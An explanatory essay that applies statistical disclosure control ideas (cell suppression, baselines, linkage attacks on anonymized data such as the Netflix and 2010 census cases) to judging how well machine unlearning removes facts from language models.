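# Judging machine unlearning by what can still be inferred: the disclosure control approach

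## What unlearning and disclosure control each try to achieve

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that chosen content no longer influences it, or so that nobody can obtain that content from it. Developers usually test the result by asking the model for the content directly. Statistical agencies use an older practice, statistical disclosure control, to limit what their published tables and files reveal about individuals. They know that withholding a number is often not enough, because readers can work it out from the numbers around it. Similarly, a fact that a developer has removed from a language model may follow from facts that remain. An assessor could therefore borrow the agencies' standard and measure how much an adversary can still infer. Whether that standard suits unlearning depends first on what each practice is meant to protect.

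### What a model retains, and why people want some of it removed

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts its parameters, typically billions of numbers, until the predictions fit a very large body of writing. The finished model contains no searchable archive of that writing, but it can reproduce some passages almost word for word, which researchers call memorization. Most of what it retains is less literal. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish observed information, which appears explicitly in the training data, from latent information, which a user can draw out of the model although no training text states it. Suppose that, according to one text, Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and, according to another, her house is in Philadelphia. The inference that Carlos will be in Philadelphia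 on Thursday is latent information, though it may be false, since he might attend by video call. "Spiderman", an artistic style, and the ability to reason mathematically are even further from observed information, and none of them is contained in any single document.

People have different reasons for wanting a model to unlearn something, which may be a person's record, a creative work or a skill. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Machine learning researchers often take this to cover models trained on the data, though that reading is still disputed. Copyright holders object when a model reproduces their work, as the New York Times did in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or mount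 a cyberattack.

The developer first divides the training data into two parts that do not overlap: a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. (When the task concerns single facts, the sets contain facts instead of documents.) Exact unlearning means training a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. Most researchers treat this retrained model as the standard for complete removal because the forget set cannot have affected it. Retraining is very expensive, and Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, add that the owners of a deployed model often no longer have full access to the original data. A developer who saved a copy of the model just before the unwanted data came in can avoid some of the cost by restarting training from that copy.

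Approximate unlearning skips the retraining. The developer instead adjusts the existing model's parameters, aiming for a model close to the one retraining would have produced. Proofs of closeness exist mainly for simple models, so for a language model the evidence has to come from testing. Suppression takes even less work: the developer trains the model to withhold certain answers, or puts a filter between the model and the user. Specialists disagree on whether suppression counts as unlearning. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a discussion among experts who said that developers were mostly using suppression in July 2025, and who knew of no developer routinely using retraining or approximate unlearning.

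Retraining, the method called "exact" unlearning, removes only the observed information that someone managed to find. Bogen and colleagues point to CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on openly licensed pictures. Some were visitors' snapshots, perhaps from Disney World, and the model can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse. In their more troubling privacy example, a developer retrains a model without any of one person's data, but the training set still includes many people who resemble her. When a user enters her address and demographic details and asks about her health, the model generalizes from the others and gives an answer that reveals her condition. The model still meets the retraining standard. Statisticians have debated cases like this for decades.

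### Three kinds of disclosure

Disclosure control grew slowly out of practical problems at national statistical offices, as *The future of statistical disclosure control* (Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) recounts, and it has no founding paper. An office must keep the risk of disclosure below a maximum and the usefulness of its data above a minimum. Without the second requirement, an office could eliminate the risk by publishing nothing.

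Cell suppression shows what disclosure control involves. Suppose a table reports 30 cases of a disease in a county and lists 17, 9 and 3 for three of its four age groups. Leaving the fourth cell blank doesn't hide its value, because a reader can subtract the other three from the total and get 1. The office therefore blanks a second cell, which would be harmless to publish, to protect the first. Even two blanks in every row and column may not be enough, because a reader can sometimes add several rows and subtract several columns so that every unknown but one cancels.

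The usual definition of disclosure dates from 1993. *Statistical Policy Working Paper 22*, a manual for US agencies from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, repeats it. The definition has three parts, which *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) illustrates with a woman named Alice.

- Identity disclosure: someone identifies the person behind a record. An attacker works out which row of a database is Alice's.
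- Attribute disclosure: the release reveals sensitive information about a person. The attacker deduces Alice's medical condition from published statistics.
- Inferential disclosure: the release lets someone determine a characteristic of a person more accurately than would otherwise have been possible. A dataset that includes Alice shows that 99 of 100 people in her zip code smoke, so the attacker guesses that she does too.

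Practitioners disagree about whether disclosure control should address the third kind, inferential disclosure. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What types of disclosures can take place and be managed*, disclosure control techniques aim only at the first two. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer think the distinction between attribute and inferential disclosure is false, because every such estimate carries some error. In its 2023 guidance for federal agencies, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treated identity and attribute disclosure as inferential disclosure at high confidence. NIST's view suits unlearning best. An adversary who questions a model is seldom certain of the answer, and it would be strange to pass a model because the adversary is only 95% sure.

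But a ban on all inference would forbid statistics. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed, roughly, that access to a database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they could not learn without it, and no useful publication can meet that goal. Agencies use a narrower standard, which counts an inference against them only if it draws on the person's own data. *Towards a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (Hawes, Brassell and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the US Census Bureau, gives the example of Maine, where the 2020 census found 90% of residents to be non-Hispanic White. Anyone can now guess with 90% certainty that a randomly chosen resident is non-Hispanic White. The paper does not count this as a disclosure, because the guess does not rest on that resident's own census response.

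This changes the verdict on some of the cases above. Watson's smoking example is hardly a disclosure by the Census Bureau's test, because if Alice smokes and her answer is removed, 98 of the remaining 99 people still smoke. The retrained model that revealed a woman's health also passes, since her data were never in it. Bogen and colleagues partly agree. They write that if she objected to the use of her data without consent, later inferences about her may not matter, provided that the other people's data and the prompt were properly obtained. But they note that California's privacy regulators treat inferred information as personal when a business uses it to build a profile of someone. Whether an inference counts as a failure therefore depends partly on why the person wanted the data removed.

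Adversaries rarely rely on a release alone. They can use information from other sources, called auxiliary information, to recover details that seemed to have been removed. NIST describes a hospital file that omits patients' names and medical numbers but lists the room and time of each test. Anyone with a second list of rooms, times and names can match the two and identify the patient behind every result. The hospital can't know whether such a list exists. Two formal standards, k-anonymity and differential privacy, differ largely in how they handle this uncertainty.

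### The Flores family

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, offer a small invented case in which all of this is visible. A language model has learned three facts:

1. Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
2. Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
3. Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.

A developer unlearns the first, which is the target fact. Asked who Camila's child is, the model no longer gives Wyatt's name, and a direct test records a success. The other two facts are still there. An adversary who extracts them needs only one rule, which Wu and colleagues write as

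(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

If X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. With Camila as X, Xavier as Z and Wyatt as Y, the target fact that Wyatt is Camila's child can be inferred again. Facts 2 and 3 are its supporting facts, and the developer is in the same position as the office that blanked one cell but still published the total.

Wu and colleagues treat the rule as certain, but among real families it is only probable, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. The adversary therefore ends up with a strong guess, which the older definition calls inferential disclosure. He may also not need to get both facts from the model. If a public marriage register names Camila and Xavier, he needs the model only to find out who Wyatt's father is, so removing fact 2 as well would not have hindered him.

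| Disclosure control | Unlearning | In the Flores family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published table | Released model | The model after the developer removes fact 1 |
| Withheld cell | Target fact | Camila's child is Wyatt |
| Printed cells and totals | Supporting facts | Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| Outside register | Auxiliary information | A marriage register naming Camila and Xavier |
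| Successive tables | Successive model versions | The model before and after the removal |

The last row matters because, as NIST warns, several releases together may leak a significant amount even when each one leaks little, and an agency can rarely recall what it has published. The same applies to a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the old version remains available alongside the new one.

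Some machine learning researchers have independently arrived at a standard similar to the Census Bureau's. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) requires that no observer can infer from a model's outputs, beyond prior knowledge, anything about what the forget set contributed on top of the retain set. Applied literally to the Flores family, this standard seems to let the model pass, because facts 2 and 3 are in the retain set and fact 1 adds almost nothing to them. An agency protecting Camila would be unlikely to accept that, since her marriage is her data too. The paper's standard protects a list of items, whereas the agency's protects a person.

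### Where the comparison is weak

US census law protects "the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual", but much of what developers want a model to unlearn was not furnished by anyone in particular. The skill of synthesizing a toxin, for example, has no respondent whose answers an assessor could imagine leaving out. The Maine exemption is also unsuitable for hazardous knowledge, because it allows whatever follows from general patterns, and the worry is precisely that a model will combine general chemistry into something specific. If the target fact is public, such as one in an encyclopedia, the adversary's auxiliary information already includes it, so no change to the model can make him less sure of it.

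A table also leaves the inference to its reader, who has to notice that a subtraction is possible and then do it, whereas a model can both hold the supporting facts and make the inference. An adversary may not even need to know the rule about husbands and fathers, because a roundabout question about Xavier's household might be enough. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) warns that users can piece a removed fact together through indirect questions. Users can also put their auxiliary information into the prompt and let the model combine it with what it retains, as in the health example. An assessor therefore has to count the model's own reasoning among the adversary's tools. That reasoning improves with newer models, so a stronger model trained on the same retained facts may well complete an inference that an earlier one could not.

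A blank cell is missing from the printed table, but after suppression, and possibly after approximate unlearning, the target fact may still be in the model's parameters, where a cleverly worded prompt can retrieve it. If the adversary gets Wyatt's name, the assessor may be unable to tell whether the model inferred it or recalled it. The harm to Camila is the same in both cases, but the remedy differs, because removing supporting facts doesn't remove a target fact that is still in the parameters.

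Agencies also have the advantage of being able to read their whole table before publishing it, whereas nobody can list the facts a model retains. Wu and colleagues first considered testing with real-world facts, but they had trouble even finding the right prompt to check whether a model knew a given fact. This was one reason they invented 100 fictitious people instead, including the Flores and Ross families.

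## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Suppose an adversary questions an unlearned model about Camila Flores and names her child correctly 55% of the time. That rate alone doesn't show whether the unlearning worked. The model gave him almost nothing if he could have done as well with a school newsletter, but a lot if he would otherwise have been picking from a list of common first names. The assessor therefore needs a second probability, the baseline, to subtract from the first. At least four baselines are possible, and they can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model.

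### Dalenius's goal, and why no useful release meets it

Dalenius's baseline was what someone could determine about a person without access to the release. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) quotes his definition, under which a disclosure has taken place if the published statistics let someone determine a value "more accurately than is possible without access" to them. This very broad definition covers people outside the survey as well as people in it, and characteristics that the survey never asked about.

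Dalenius then helped a US federal subcommittee apply the definition in the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978). One table in the report shows 30 benefit recipients in a county, 28 of them Black, so a reader can infer that a given recipient is Black with probability 0.93. The subcommittee counted this as a disclosure but left each agency to decide whether to prevent it, so at that stage the definition identified what an agency should weigh.

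Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, treated it as a guarantee instead, and proved that nobody can give that guarantee and still publish something useful. In their opening example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database yields the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio interviewer, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns relatively little from the remark alone, but by combining it with the database he learns her exact height, even if her own height is not in the database.

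In the proof, any useful output can play the part of the Lithuanian average:

1. A release is useful if readers can learn something from it that they could not have guessed. Write what they learn as a string of bits, w. Dwork and Naor measure how hard w is to guess by its min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of its most likely value. With 20 bits of min-entropy, the best possible guess succeeds about once in a million tries.
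2. Let y be a secret about someone, ℓ bits long, that the release does not reveal by itself.
3. Imagine a person who knows the database. He picks a random seed s and uses it to distil from w a shorter string r, also ℓ bits long. If w has enough min-entropy (at least 3ℓ bits and a margin), r looks almost perfectly random to anyone who doesn't know w.
4. He uses r to mask the secret, flipping each bit of y where r has a 1. If y is 1011 and r is 0110, the masked secret is 1101. He hands the adversary the seed and the masked secret.
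5. Without the release, the adversary can do almost nothing with 1101, because any four-bit secret could have produced it.
6. With the release, he reads off w, recomputes r from w and s, flips the same bits back and recovers 1011.

The release therefore raises his chance of learning the secret by at least

1 − (γ + μ + η + 2^−ℓ)

Here γ is the chance that the database holds no secret of the right length, μ bounds the chance of finding the secret from the release without any help, and η measures how far r is from truly random. All of these can be small, so the difference can be close to 1. Adding noise to the release doesn't restore the guarantee, because a more elaborate version of step 3 produces the same r from any string close enough to w.

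Dwork and Naor concede that this adversary is "arguably contrived", and they do not think agencies should give up on limiting disclosure. They conclude that any discussion of limiting it has to deal with auxiliary information. The construction is perhaps less contrived for a language model than for a table, because a model can answer so many questions that ordinary remarks could serve as the masked secret. For example, "Camila's boy has the same name as the town's first mayor" does not reveal the boy's name until a model supplies the mayor's. The developer could remove every fact about the Flores and Ross families without preventing this disclosure.

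### The smoker who was not in the study

Abowd and Hawes's second objection to Dalenius's comparison is that it condemns inferences nobody should want to prevent. In 1954 Hammond and Horn published the first statistics linking cigarettes to death from lung cancer, based on a cohort of 187,866 men. If an insurer today sees a man born in 1990 smoking, it can conclude that he is more likely than a non-smoker to die of lung cancer, and charge him more. The insurer knows more about him with the statistics than without them, so Dalenius's definition counts this as a disclosure. The inference also harms him, but the study ended decades before he was born and cannot contain his record. As with the residents of Maine, there is no breach of confidentiality. Abowd and Hawes add that a rule against such inferences would forbid publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer.

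The difference lies in which two probabilities one compares. Let D be the fact about the person, S the published statistics and E whatever the attacker knows from elsewhere. Dalenius compares

P(D | S, E) with P(D | E)

that is, the attacker's belief after publication with his belief before it. Abowd and Hawes instead compare

P(D | S computed with the person's record, E) with P(D | S computed without it, E)

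Both beliefs now come after publication. The link between smoking and cancer affects both, so it cancels out and leaves only the effect of the person's own record. The man born in 1990 has no such record, so the two probabilities are identical. Dwork described the same idea in *Differential Privacy* as the increased risk to someone's privacy from taking part in a database.

### Four baselines and one worked case

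The difference between two such probabilities gives the assessor a measure, excess inferability:

excess = P(adversary gets the target fact from the unlearned model) − P(the same adversary gets it at the baseline)

Dwork and Naor's theorem also uses the difference between an adversary's chances of success with a release and without it. The adversary must have the same skill, auxiliary information and time in both cases, or the result will partly reflect those differences rather than the effect of the release.

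The strictest baseline is **no inferability at all**, which subtracts zero from the adversary's score. Every correct answer then counts against the developer, including lucky guesses. If the target fact is a yes-or-no answer, an adversary who tosses a coin scores 0.5 on average. This baseline makes sense only for something nobody could guess, such as a long random password.

A more lenient baseline is **the adversary without the model**, who has the same auxiliary information but cannot query the model. Dalenius used this comparison to prohibit any gain from access, whereas here it measures the gain. Watson notes that the comparison is difficult in practice because nobody has a clear way to establish what an adversary already knew.

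The baseline can also be a retrained model, the usual standard for complete removal. If the forget set contains everything about one person, this comparison closely matches Abowd and Hawes's, but with a model in place of the statistics.

The last candidate is **what could be inferred before the data were stored**, which some database researchers use to judge deletions. This baseline can differ from retraining because other facts may arrive between storage and deletion. Suppose a developer learns in January that Xavier is Camila's husband, in February that Wyatt is her child, and in March that Xavier is Wyatt's father. In January, nobody could have inferred from the collected data that Wyatt was Camila's child. But a model retrained in April without the February fact would still be trained on the other two, from which someone could infer it.

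Suppose the adversary infers a target fact correctly with probability 0.98 from the original model, 0.55 from the unlearned model, 0.40 from a retrained model and 0.05 without any model.

| Baseline | Adversary's chance at the baseline | Excess of the unlearned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No inferability at all | 0 | 0.55 |
| Adversary without the model | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Retrained model | 0.40 | 0.15 |
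| Before the data were stored | Probably 0.05 to 0.40, depending on which supporting facts came first | Probably 0.15 to 0.50 |

A developer might well report only the fall from 0.98 to 0.55, a reduction of 0.43, without using any of these baselines. Retraining would have achieved a reduction of 0.58, so the unlearning achieved about three quarters of what retraining would have. It achieved less than half of the 0.93 reduction that would have come from removing the model altogether.

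The excess of 0.50 has two parts with different remedies. The gap of 0.15 between the unlearned and the retrained model remains because the unlearning was incomplete, and a better method might close it. The other 0.35 is the retrained model's advantage over no model. It comes from the retained data, so even perfect unlearning of the forget set would leave it in place. The developer could reduce it only by removing some of what the model was supposed to keep.

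Subtracting the baseline works poorly for facts that are very hard to guess. If a model raises the chance of guessing an identity number from one in a million to one in a thousand, the difference is only about 0.001, though the adversary is a thousand times more likely to succeed. For such facts, the assessor should also report the ratio.

Averaging an attack's advantage over the baseline can also mislead. Abowd and Hawes describe a simulated attack on the 2010 US census, in which Census Bureau researchers inferred people's race and ethnicity from published tables and commercial data. When they matched someone who was the only person of that sex and age on the block, they were right 94.6% of the time. A simpler attacker could have guessed that everyone belonged to the block's most common group. That guess is always right for members of the group, so the attack, which was right about them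 95.3% of the time, had no advantage. The guess is always wrong for everyone else, and the attack was right about them 89.2% of the time. The reported rates imply that about 88% of the matched people belonged to the most common group, so the average advantage was only about 7 percentage points, even though it was 89 for people outside that group. An assessor who averages over hundreds of target facts could likewise miss a large excess if most of the facts were easy to guess, so it is better to calculate the excess for each fact.

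### Facts that follow from what the model keeps

The retrained baseline has an awkward consequence when the retained data entail the target fact. Treat the Flores family rule as certain, and suppose the adversary can reliably extract both supporting facts. He then infers Camila's child from the unlearned model with probability 1. The retrained model also knows both supporting facts, so he succeeds there with probability 1 as well, and the excess is

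1 − 1 = 0

The unlearned model passes against the retrained baseline with an excess of zero, although the adversary can infer the fact with certainty. Against the adversary without the model, if we keep his probability of 0.05, the excess is 0.95. The original model would also pass against the retrained baseline, because the adversary can't do better than probability 1 with it either. So for an entailed fact, comparing with the retrained baseline can't distinguish a developer who did the unlearning from one who did nothing. Asking the model directly about Camila's child would at least expose the developer who did nothing.

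*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion by comparing two worlds. In the real world, a user sends data to a company and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, she never contacts the company, and the other users follow the same rules of behaviour as before. The company has complied if its memory, together with everything it has communicated to others, has almost the same probability distribution in both worlds. This is stricter than the law in some ways. Garg and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring a company to delete the data but not what the company derived from it, whereas their definition requires the company to delete both.

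Garg and colleagues are more lenient about dependencies that users create. Suppose a user gives the company her name, and the company returns a hash of it, a scrambled code that it computes with a secret function. She then stores the code with the same company without saying what it is. Later she asks the company to delete her name. The code still carries information about the name, but the company doesn't know that she stored it. Garg and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect the company to find the code, so under their definition the company doesn't have to delete it unless she asks for that as well. They formalize this by stipulating that the user making the request sends no messages to the other users and asks for the deletion of everything she sent, so the guarantee doesn't cover a disguised copy that she leaves behind.

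Suppose Camila told the company about her child, and Xavier independently told it that he is married to her and has a son. In the ideal world, Camila says nothing and Xavier still tells the company both facts. The company can therefore comply while keeping Xavier's facts, even though anyone who reads its memory can work out what Camila asked it to delete.

The company storing the code is treated leniently because it cannot know what it is storing. That excuse is weaker for a developer who knows how family relations work and can search for facts that reveal the target. Garg and colleagues were writing for companies that want to honour deletion requests and need to know when they have done so. An assessor who wants to know what an adversary can still find out cannot learn this from compliance with their definition.

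### What models infer about content they never saw

An entailed fact is the extreme case. In the worked example, the retrained model gives the adversary a chance of 0.40 of finding the fact, even though the model never saw it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact that its training documents imply but don't state. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance between known cities and "City 50337", a made-up label for Paris. None of the documents identified the city, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not just pick a near neighbour. The researchers then asked what City 50337 was, without including any of these documents in the prompt, and the model could identify it as Paris.

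They hid five cities in this way, and set four other tasks with the same structure:

| Task | Training documents | What the model had to state | Result for GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | Distances from a hidden city to known ones | The city | Right 56% of the time on average |
| Coins | Flips of a biased coin | The bias | Low accuracy, but its answers distinguished a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 trained models |
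| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a function | The function's definition | Right for most of the simple functions, weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two functions without names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value |

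Treutlein and colleagues needed a baseline because a model asked to define a function may answer "x + 14" without having learned anything about that function. For most questions, they therefore measured how often the model gave the same answer when asked about a different label. They also put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of a model without the extra training. That model did worse than the trained models, which suggests that the trained models made the inference during training rather than when questioned.

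It is hard to say how far this carries over to ordinary training. The researchers built thousands of documents around each hidden city, and real text rarely contains so many clues to a single fact. They described the ability as unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it on material that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Both are now far behind current models, so their failures in 2024 are weak evidence about what models can infer today.

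A year later O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran an experiment much closer to real retraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text without documents about biology that someone could misuse. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. They tested the models with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores 25%, and trained only until the models could reach about 50%. The filtered models did poorly on the test, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

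So these models inferred little of the missing information from hints. But they were small, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, which probably removed many of the hints as well. The filtered models could also still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt. An adversary who has the right papers would therefore get more from such a model than one who only asks questions, which would raise the retrained baseline.

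O'Brien and colleagues released their models, which helps assessors, who can rarely afford to retrain a model themselves. Anyone can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. The comparison is a little unfair to the unlearning method because the filter also removed harmless biology. The filtered model therefore probably contains less information than a model retrained with only the hazardous passages removed, and the excess information in the unlearned model will look larger than it should.

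In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved exactly what complete filtering achieves. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let H be a randomly drawn set of harmful documents, let the safe documents be an independent draw, and let Θ be the parameters of a model trained on the safe documents alone. Then

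I(H; Θ) = 0

Someone who reads every parameter of the model learns nothing about which harmful documents the filter removed. But Rosati and colleagues point out that this result covers only that particular sample, not everything the model knows about the task. A student who has never seen tomorrow's arithmetic test has no information about which sums are on it but may still get them all right. Similarly, a model can learn enough from safe data to do the harmful task.

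Their proof also depends on the harmful and safe documents being independent. In the Flores family they are not, because facts about Xavier's wife and Xavier's son are evidence about Camila's child, so even a perfectly retrained model carries information about the forget set. In general, retraining guarantees only that the model carries no information about the forget set beyond what the retain set already reveals. This is close to the standard in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, which also allows facts in the forget set to be inferred from the retain set.

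### Which baseline suits which purpose

For the erasure of personal data, the retrained model is the best of the four baselines, provided that the forget set covers the person and not just the item she complained about. She can reasonably ask to be in the position of someone whose data the developer never used. She has a much weaker claim against what the model learned from other people, which is Abowd and Hawes's point about the young smoker. Using the adversary without the model as the baseline would hold the developer responsible for every such generalization. (What the law demands may be different again.)

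Camila's forget set should therefore include her marriage as well as her child. Even then, an adversary with the marriage register can infer that Wyatt is her child from the fact that Xavier is his father. A retrained model would still reveal that fact, so the model passes under this baseline. This result is uncomfortable because Camila is no better off than if the model had failed, but the remaining fact is about Xavier and Wyatt, who haven't asked anyone to forget it. The pre-storage baseline would protect her better, but only by making the developer responsible for everything that other people revealed later.

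For hazardous knowledge, the baseline should be an adversary without the model. Such knowledge has no respondent whose data could be left out, and a dangerous answer is equally dangerous whether the model memorized it or worked it out. If the target in the worked case were a step in making a weapon, the relevant excess would be 0.50. An assessor who instead reported 0.15, the excess over a retrained model, would leave out most of the help the model gives the adversary.

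This baseline has a weakness too, because the adversary without the model still has libraries, search engines and other companies' models. As those models improve, his chance without the model under test might rise from 0.05 to 0.50, and the excess would shrink to 0.05 even though the model under test had not changed. Each developer could then excuse its own model by pointing to everyone else's. An assessor can guard against this by measuring the adversary's chance both with and without access to comparable models, and reporting both figures. If the excess is large only when the other models are absent, removing the knowledge from one model will do little good unless the other developers remove it too.

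## Choosing the adversary: what linkage attacks on anonymized data show

Excess inferability compares one adversary's success with and without the model, so the result depends on who the adversary is. A stranger may learn nothing about Camila Flores from a model, while her neighbour, who already knows what to ask, could use it to learn her child's name. Holders of personal data have faced this problem for decades. Several published files after removing the names, assuming that readers would know little about the people in them. The attacks that followed show what an assessor has to decide before testing a model.

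### How a linkage attack works

A linkage attack matches records without names to a list with names, using attributes that appear in both. Suppose a clinic publishes this file for researchers:

| Row | Born | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1961 | F | 2210 | Asthma |
| 2 | 1961 | F | 2214 | Diabetes |
| 3 | 1978 | M | 2210 | Epilepsy |
| 4 | 1978 | M | 2210 | Asthma |
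| 5 | 1990 | F | 2214 | Depression |

A swimming club publishes its members' names with their year of birth, sex and postcode. Ana Ruiz is a woman born in 1961 who lives in 2214. Only row 2 fits her, so anyone with both files concludes that she has diabetes. Tom Beck, born in 1978, lives in 2210 and fits rows 3 and 4, so the adversary can say only that he has epilepsy or asthma. (k-anonymity, a well-known response to linkage, tries to put everyone in Tom's position.)

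Lena Voss, born in 1990, also fits exactly one row, and the adversary concludes that she has depression. But Lena has never been to the clinic. Row 5 belongs to another woman of the same age and postcode, who doesn't swim. Nothing in the two files distinguishes this match from Ana's. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) calls such matches putative, meaning unconfirmed claims about who a record belongs to. A match becomes a confirmed re-identification only when someone checks that it is correct.

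Linkage attacks became famous when Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the medical record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts. In the 1990s a state agency had given researchers the medical records of about 135,000 public employees and their relatives. The records had no names but included each patient's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney knew that Weld lived in Cambridge and bought the city's voter list for 20 dollars. Six people on the list had his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code, so she could pick out his record. She also estimated that the same three attributes single out 87% of Americans.

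The match to Weld was uncertain for the same reason as the match to Lena. The voter list covered about 55,000 people in a city of nearly 100,000, so an unregistered man could have had the same birth date and ZIP code. Sweeney could check the record against newspaper reports of Weld's collapse at a graduation ceremony in 1996, but most patients would have had no such coverage.

In August 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with each name replaced by a number. The file had no column for birth dates or ZIP codes. But user 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, and for several people with the same surname. Within days, New York Times reporters traced the searches to a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed they were hers. AOL could not have prevented this by blurring a few standard columns, because the identifying details were scattered through the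 searches.

### Eight film ratings

Later that year Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told contestants that even a subscriber who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify them reliably, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an adversary would need to know. They drew a subscriber's record at random, gave their algorithm a few of the ratings with errors added, and checked whether it could find the record. The algorithm gave more weight to agreement on obscure films than on popular ones, and declared a match only if the best candidate scored well above the second best.

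With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, the algorithm could single out 99% of records. With two ratings and dates up to three days off, it could single out 68%. Without dates, it identified 84% of subscribers from six correct ratings out of eight if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

A short calculation shows why so few ratings are enough. Suppose a wrong record agrees with the target's on at most a share 1 − δ of her ratings. The chance that it agrees on m ratings picked at random is then at most (1 − δ)^m. Among N records, the expected number of wrong ones that survive all m checks is at most

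N(1 − δ)^m

For the Netflix file, 26 ratings bring this below 0.01 when δ = 0.5, and a file with twice as many subscribers would require only one more. An adversary would usually need fewer than 26, because most subscribers had nobody in the file who resembled them that closely. If someone does resemble the target more closely, the adversary learns nearly as much from that person's record as from the target's own.

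Narayanan and Shmatikov also had to consider that a target might not be in the file, since it included only about an eighth of Netflix subscribers. They deleted the target's record and ran the algorithm again. With high probability, it correctly returned no match.

All these percentages come from simulated knowledge, which Narayanan and Shmatikov made by copying ratings out of the Netflix file and adding errors. In a much smaller test with real outside knowledge, they took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, and matched two of them to Netflix records. For one of the two, the best candidate was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next, so the match is unlikely to be chance. His Netflix ratings let them infer political views that his public ratings didn't reveal. Two matches are too few to show how often such an attack would work, and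 they called the test a proof of concept. Abowd and Schmutte confuse the simulation with this test when they write that the attack re-identified "a large share" of the users in the file by matching them to IMDb.

### The 2010 census and the question of chance

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them for single blocks, some with only one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), most of them current or former Bureau staff, used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to work back to the individual records. The simplest cases can be worked out by hand. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table lists a single White resident, another a man aged 25 to 29, and a third a non-Hispanic person. Combined, these tables give a complete record that none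 of them contains alone.

For larger blocks, the researchers treated every published count as an equation and used software to find records that satisfied all of them. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million residents, only one set of records fits if age is given in narrow groups. An attacker can tell from the tables alone which blocks these are. He then links the records to a commercial database of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and adds the race and ethnicity from the tables to each name.

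Outsiders first heard of this work through slides and tweets, and then through court filings in 2021, which reported that 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched a real person on block, age, sex, race and ethnicity. The Bureau had not said how many would match by luck. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, estimated it themselves:

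1. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, drew random combinations of age and sex, and found someone with that combination on the block 52.6% of the time.
2. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people.
3. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%.

The attack seemed to beat random guessing by less than six percentage points, and Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that it posed no credible threat. They were right to use a control, but theirs overstated how well random guessing works, because it counted a guess as a hit whenever anyone on the block fitted it. On a block with one woman of 40, ten guesses of "woman, 40" would all count as hits. Abowd and colleagues let each real person match only one record, and they object that ignoring this rule inflates the match rate.

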